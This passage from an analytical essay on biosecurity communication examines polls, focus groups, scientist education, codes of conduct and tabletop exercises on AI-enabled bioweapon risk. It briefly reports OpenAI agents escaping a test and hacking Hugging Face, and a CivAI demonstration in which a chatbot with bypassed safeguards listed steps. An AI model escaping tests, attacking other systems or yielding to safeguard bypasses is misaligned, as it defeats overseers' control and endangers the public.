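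This method ranks messages against each other, so one message must come last even if they all work. It measures which messages people find compelling, not whether those messages change their opinions or lead them to write to anyone. The weapons theme was also not limited to biology.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should mobilise people about jobs and children, and that this would create demand for broader measures against AI risks. That may be right for rules on AI companies, but it seems less promising for biosecurity. A legislator who hears from worried parents can respond with a law about children and chatbots, and has no reason to add a section on DNA orders.

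How people react to warnings about AI also depends on who gives them. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions to scripts about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This fits Quinnipiac's finding in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Several people who recorded answers for Slingshot also brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

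For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Engagious found this account much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, the result is a problem for people who warn about biological weapons, because they have no comparable incident to describe. They may be tempted to present a laboratory test or a blocked request as an attack, as some headlines did in September.

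Fear may not be necessary for public support, however. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, so a proposal as narrow as screening should appeal to them.

An experiment on public warnings about AI and biological weapons would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group a general warning, a second group the same warning with an explanation of DNA-synthesis screening, and a third an unrelated article. The warning would not have to contain anything useful to an attacker. Researchers could measure worry, trust and support for a screening law straight away and again a month later. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support from 60% to 65%.

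### What can public opinion do for a bill?

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that the public does not consider important. DNA-synthesis screening has followed this pattern so far, and a large majority in a poll may not change it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a constituency, and 80% of them tell a pollster that they support compulsory screening. If 6% of all voters (18,000 people) put AI among their top two issues, and one in 20 of those would switch candidates over screening, the issue would shift 900 votes, or 0.3% of the total. A legislator in a very close race might care about that, but most would give more weight to an objection from a local employer or a donor.

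Broad agreement still lets a legislator who already favours a bill vote for it without much risk, and makes it harder for opponents to claim that the public is against it. Annenberg found that even 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that opinions about which presidential candidate would have handled the issue better were less divided by party than on any other issue in the survey.

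It is less clear whether this agreement gives politicians a reason to hurry. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, thinks either party could benefit by convincing voters that it has the right approach. But the Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, which could also mean that neither expects to lose much by waiting.

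Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, have become a prominent issue in major political races. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of respondents would oppose one in their community, most often because of electricity costs. People can see a data centre from the road, but they are unlikely to notice a package of synthetic DNA delivered nearby.

Voters' low concern about AI could change very quickly after an attack. In The Argument's discussion of its poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to higher biodefence spending, and officials used plans they already had. What people say they want before an attack may therefore be a poor guide to what they would demand after one, when they might well accept a much harsher law than the one they had ignored.

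None of these polls appears to have asked about DNA-synthesis screening, so campaigners do not yet have direct evidence that voters want their main proposal. A legislator who wants to cite public support for it has to rely on questions about AI in general. A useful poll would explain in a sentence what screening is, say that it adds some cost and delay to research, and then ask whether people would still support it and whether it would affect their vote.

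## Teaching scientists, students and officials

Most voters will probably never hear of DNA-synthesis screening, but fairly few people decide whether to run a risky experiment, publish a sensitive finding or pay for a safeguard. Some organisations try to teach those people about misuse. A course is meant to prepare them to judge cases that nobody has thought of yet, possibly years later, so its results are much harder to see than those of a warning, which is meant to prompt action soon.

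The drug-company scientists who searched for poisons did so only after a conference invitation made them think about misuse for the first time. Their story is a good argument for teaching scientists about misuse, but it also shows a risk, since such teaching could prompt similar searches.

### Why a weapons treaty led to seminars for biologists

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, binds governments, but no government can watch every laboratory, so much depends on whether scientists notice that their own work could do harm. Education has been a theme of the treaty's reviews, held about every five years, since the second one in 1986, according to the National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011). Malcolm Dando of Bradford University recalls that in 2008 the member countries noted that formal requirements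 for courses, "including possible mandatory components", could help, though this wording did not oblige any country to teach them.

More than 50 people met in September 2005 to discuss education about dual-use research, and according to the National Academies, the discussion exposed how little data there was on what scientists knew. The organisers then surveyed American life scientists who belonged to a large scientific society. Most respondents wanted professional societies to write a code of conduct, but only a minority supported more federal oversight. They were more willing to accept limits on access to dangerous organisms than limits on knowledge, and they supported compulsory training.

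These answers describe attitudes, and people who say they favour training may still ignore what it teaches. Dando cites surveys in Europe and Asia which suggest that scientists know little about the subject partly because universities seldom cover it. As a result, he notes, the people who would have to teach it never learned it themselves.

Dando and a colleague, Brian Rappert, tried to break this circle from the mid-2000s by taking seminars to scientists, beginning with a series of ninety. Other educators tried cartoons. Yet in *Towards a International Biosecurity Education Network (IBSEN)* (2024), Millett, Dando and Shang were still arguing for a permanent network, drawing on how the nuclear and chemical fields teach security. Their proposal suggests that nearly two decades of seminars and codes had not made such teaching routine. In September 2026 the World Health Organization released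 new training tools on the oversight of dual-use research, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

### What the Tianjin Guidelines ask of scientists

Codes of conduct are a cheaper way to reach scientists than seminars. One of the most ambitious began as a document that China and Pakistan submitted to the treaty's members in 2018. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of scientific academies, turned it into ten principles. They kept in touch with the American State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, although the two governments agree on little else about biological security. The Chinese ministry says that scientists from four continents gave advice at two workshops.

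Under *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021), scientists should know that others could use biology to make weapons, and should take measures against the misuse of "biological products, data, expertise, or equipment". Other principles cover the law, research management, education and training, and how to communicate findings. The guidelines define "scientists" to include people who fund, teach, publish or supervise research. They predate ChatGPT, but on a plain reading they would apply to someone who releases a biological design tool or the data used to train one.

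Compliance is voluntary, and institutions can use the principles to update their existing codes. The InterAcademy Partnership, which has more than 140 member academies, endorsed the guidelines, and supporters then urged the treaty's members to do the same. The endorsement is not evidence that biologists in those academies' countries have read the guidelines or changed their practice because of them.

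No published study seems to have shown that training or a code of conduct changed how scientists behave, partly because the best outcome, an experiment that somebody decided not to do, leaves no record. Researchers could come closer to measuring behaviour by giving trained and untrained scientists the same mock research proposal, with a hidden hazard, and counting how many ask for advice. If 30% of the untrained group and 45% of the trained group did so, a study with about 160 people in each group would probably detect the difference. This would only test whether scientists recognise a hazard on paper, but it would be more informative than asking them at the end of a seminar whether they found it useful.

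### Rules for a discussion group

AI seems to have reached specialist biosecurity courses sooner than ordinary biology degrees, many of which do not cover misuse at all. BlueDot Impact runs an online course for newcomers on preventing pandemics. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance for the course, last updated in May 2024, addresses how to let students talk freely without inventing weapons, a problem that every teacher of this subject faces.

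Their first rule is that nobody should brainstorm new ways to cause harm. They do not expect any one conversation to do much damage. But few professionals concentrate on the most extreme catastrophes, so many keen students together could produce most of the new ideas for causing one.

Students should use well-known historical cases where they can. The facts are already widely available, and Bakerlee and Alexanian say these cases were enough for them to work out their own priorities. If students need to discuss a threat worse than any historical case, they may imagine a respiratory virus that kills almost everyone it infects, so long as nobody speculates about how it works.

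Students should consult others, preferably people with more experience, before publishing a blog post or organising a hackathon on the subject. A student who consults nobody may be the least cautious person to have had the idea, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Under the guidance, a student can also interrupt a conversation that goes wrong or steer it back to a historical example. Sometimes changing the subject is better, because people who hear an objection will realize that the last remark was worth remembering.

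Most usefully, Bakerlee and Alexanian list topics that they and some experienced colleagues consider generally safe. In several cases they separate a general point from the details that would make it hazardous:

| Generally safe to discuss | Hazardous |
|---|---|
| Some DNA sellers do not screen orders adequately | Which sellers these are |
| How much chatbots can currently help with well-known weapons | Whether chatbots can think of new ones |
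| An imaginary virus with extreme properties | The biology that would produce those properties |

Critics complain that rules like these make people too reticent. Bakerlee and Alexanian raise the complaint in their own guidance, asking whether such norms are "awful for epistemics", meaning bad for working out what is true. They reply "Agreed, it's awful", and accept that caution hampers coordination and confuses newcomers. They justify the norms by arguing that someone in a reading group can rarely do anything useful with a hazardous detail, whereas a person who could build a defence may need it. The list of safe topics is meant to reduce fear, and they tell students not to panic if their thesis has about as much potential for misuse as any other in biology.

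That answer is reasonable for a ten-person reading group but less convincing as training for a career, because a student who always asks senior people for permission may never learn to judge a hazard, and the senior people may share a blind spot. Some students may also hesitate to admit a mistake to someone who might fund them, or to disagree with that person, which is presumably why the guidance specifies that Alexanian is not a grantmaker in the field and offers a way to contact Bakerlee anonymously.

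The 2024 guidance's rule about chatbots and new weapons is also out of date. Anthropic now publishes its judgement of whether its models have crossed a threshold for helping with new weapons. A student who followed the rule strictly might hesitate to discuss a company's safety report, so the rule needs to distinguish a company's overall judgement of a model from the ideas the model produced.

BlueDot could test whether the rules make students too timid by asking them, before and after the course, which of a dozen topics they would be willing to discuss in public, then comparing their answers with the list. If graduates refused to discuss items on the safe list, that would be some evidence for the complaint about reticence.

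### An explainer that anyone can read

People who read about biological threats outside a course have no instructor to change the subject. Bioweapon.AI, a website launched in 2026, is an essay of about 11,600 words for the general public. It covers past attacks by individuals and groups, several governments' weapons programmes, four obstacles that have stopped most attackers (money, equipment, knowledge and skill), and eight policies that could help.

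The choice of history follows the same principle as the BlueDot rules. The essay also gives plenty of space to attackers who failed, in line with Expert 5 from the 80,000 Hours interviews, who wanted the public to hear more about the practical obstacles. For readers who doubt the danger from AI, the essay argues that most of the policies, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, would also help against natural pandemics. It cites an estimate that the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within 25 years is about 50%.

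Other choices are harder to defend. The essay repeats some of the most vivid details from The New York Times' transcripts and explains how an attacker might combine several commercial services to attract less attention. A reader deciding whether to support better ventilation in schools doesn't need either. The essay also presents the evidence unevenly. It reports twice that a chatbot outscored 94% of virologists, but mentions the laboratory trial in which most beginners failed only in passing, without giving the result. A reader could learn a lot about biological weapons from the essay and still have a mistaken idea of what AI has been shown to do for a beginner.

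### A fictional pandemic in Munich

Officials have less time than students, so organisations often teach them through tabletop exercises like Dark Winter. NTI has run five with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. One of the earlier exercises, about an outbreak in an invented country, showed that experts disagreed over whether the United Nations needed a permanent coordinator, according to NTI. Twenty-two senior leaders took part in the fourth, in 2022.

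The fifth exercise, in February 2025, was about AI. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants besides the two chairs, including a Harvard professor, two people from the DNA company Twist, the head of a Chinese AI safety organisation and a former president of NTI. Several were former senior officials, but only one, the director of a German military microbiology institute, is listed with a government post. The exercise therefore mostly reached people who advise officials.

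The story unfolded in three steps, which the organisers presented partly through invented news broadcasts:

1. In July 2026 doctors detect an unusual outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia. There are about 55,000 cases in 13 countries, and scientists suspect that someone engineered the virus.
2. Four weeks later there are more than 360,000 cases. Investigators identify an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used biological design tools.
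3. By August 2027 more than 60 million people have died. The participants, now members of an international commission, have to recommend how to prevent a repetition.

In the last step, NTI gave the participants a set of options. They rated each one for effectiveness, feasibility and possible harm to research, then decided whether to adopt it, reject it or study it further.

| Option | What participants thought |
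|---|---|
| Give powerful design tools only to users with a legitimate purpose | The most promising: feasible, moderately to highly effective, and unlikely to hold back science if done well |
| Reward good practice, for example through research grants | Useful, especially within one country |
| Build screening into the design tools | Valuable in principle, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but might not deter a determined attacker |
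| Punish misuse through national or international measures | Sharply divided |
| Restrict the data used to train the tools | The least support, since much of the data is already public |

Several participants warned that codes of conduct could become "security theater". This criticism is fair if the purpose is to stop terrorists, but the Tianjin Guidelines mostly address well-meaning scientists, and a code could help them avoid a mistake even if it had no effect on anyone else. The objection to restricting data was also incomplete, because the participants hardly discussed data that is still private or not yet collected.

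Participants found the scenario plausible, and none favoured waiting to see what happened, but they gave these opinions during an event designed to feel real. Hayley Severance of NTI writes that storytelling helps people absorb information and that simulated newscasts motivate them to act. She may be right, but the organisers do not seem to have asked participants for their views beforehand, so we can't tell whether the event changed anyone's mind. The death toll followed from assumptions about how deadly the virus was and when a vaccine would arrive, so it isn't evidence of danger either.

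It is equally hard to say what changed afterwards. Severance and colleagues made four recommendations, which they note are not necessarily the participants' views. These included national institutes for AI safety and an international platform to share good practice, for which they suggested a forum NTI had already set up. NTI has since released a framework for controlling access to biological AI tools, which it lists in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. It has also started six-monthly reviews of new developments and convened two working groups with more than 50 experts, according to NTI's *Nikki Teran, PhD*. None of these steps is a government decision. The framework matches the participants' favourite option, but NTI had presented that option to them, so it was already interested in the idea.

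The public report also contains more biology than its recommendations required. It identifies the natural virus that the fictional group altered, describes the effect of the change and mentions a second plan. It gives no instructions, so this is mainly an attention hazard. NTI could have given the details to the 14 people in the room and left them out of the public report.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger RAND programme of ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Running the exercise ten times makes the result less dependent on who attended. Participants' recommendations depended on a few basic judgements, such as whether AI only amplifies existing biological threats or changes them completely. They gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance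 and early warning, an option missing from NTI's list of ways to prevent misuse. The two results do not conflict, but they show how strongly the organisers' questions shape what officials appear to want.

### A private demonstration and a public meeting

A live demonstration takes much less time than an exercise. CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI by showing them what it can do, has a demonstration about biological threats that it keeps private to avoid inspiring anyone. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) describes what happened when CivAI's co-founder Lucas Hansen showed it to a reporter. A chatbot whose safeguards Hansen had bypassed produced 13 steps within seconds. The article named the pathogen and quoted part of one step, which made public some of what CivAI had kept private. If CivAI shows the same thing to legislators,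 it could ask them not to repeat the details. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee seem to have kept such details private after their closed briefing in April 2026.

CivAI also supplied numbers that a legislator would remember. It estimated that 30,000 people in the world could have recreated such a virus in 2022 and that AI had raised this to 200,000 by 2025. It projected 1.5 million for 2028, which continues growth of roughly sevenfold every three years. Gross does not explain how CivAI reached these figures, and there is reason to doubt them because, in the February 2026 trial, chatbots from 2025 did not help more beginners finish the laboratory work. Hansen himself told her that many difficult steps remained.

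The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded body of former senior policymakers, held a public meeting on 4 June 2026 with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, RAND and NTI, and Kevin Esvelt. According to the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), the first panel was to discuss how developers handle information hazards. The organisers did not broadcast the meeting live but promised to release a recording later. They gave no reason, though the delay would let them remove a careless remark.

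HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* reports that the commission added AI to its technology priorities for biodefence a month later, its first addition since it published the original 15 in 2021. This is the clearest result of any event in this section, because the commission itself linked the decision to the meeting. But the commission changed only its own advice. It asked for investment in areas including disease surveillance, secure facilities for testing AI models, and better DNA-synthesis screening, which Congress would have to fund.

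The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's brief for policymakers, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), also shows how mistakes can get into teaching material. It describes the Microsoft research as showing that redesigned proteins kept their function, which was only a prediction. It also leaves out the repair to the screening software, which largely fixed that problem. It cites trials in which chatbots helped people write better plans for acquiring weapons, but not the trial in which chatbots failed to help beginners with laboratory work. It calls for more trials of uplift but cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which does not measure uplift. A congressional aide who relied on the brief would come away more worried than the evidence justifies.

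### Reach, cost and evidence

| Method | Reach | Main cost | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminars and codes for scientists | Ninety early seminars; a network of more than 140 academies endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines | Teaching time, and teachers who know the subject | Surveys of awareness and attitudes; no demonstrated change in conduct |
| BlueDot's discussion rules | People on one online course, and anyone who finds the document | Little money, but a narrower discussion | The authors' own judgement |
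| NTI's Munich exercise | 14 people | Videos, a disease model and the time of senior people | Opinions during the event |
| RAND's exercises | 119 people | Ten sessions of the same kind | Opinions during the events, repeated across groups |
| The commission's June meeting | Those who attended, and later viewers | A day of experts' time | A change in the commission's own priorities |

The methods that reach the most people probably influence each person least. An exercise for 14 people could be worth more than a code for a million scientists if one of the 14 later writes a rule. But none of these organisations has measured what people knew or did before and after, so a government that could fund only one of them would have to rely largely on the organisers' own claims.

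Another problem with teaching officials is that they leave their jobs. If an agency trains everyone once and loses a quarter of its staff each year, only about 32% of the people in those jobs will have had the training after four years. The White House's biosecurity team disappeared much faster than that in 2025. Scientists change jobs too, but they usually stay in science and can pass on what they learn to students. Turnover is a reason to attach a short course to something people need repeatedly, such as a research grant or a security clearance, so that it reaches new arrivals automatically. If agencies introduced the requirement in some programmes before others, they could compare how often trained and untrained applicants report a possible hazard.
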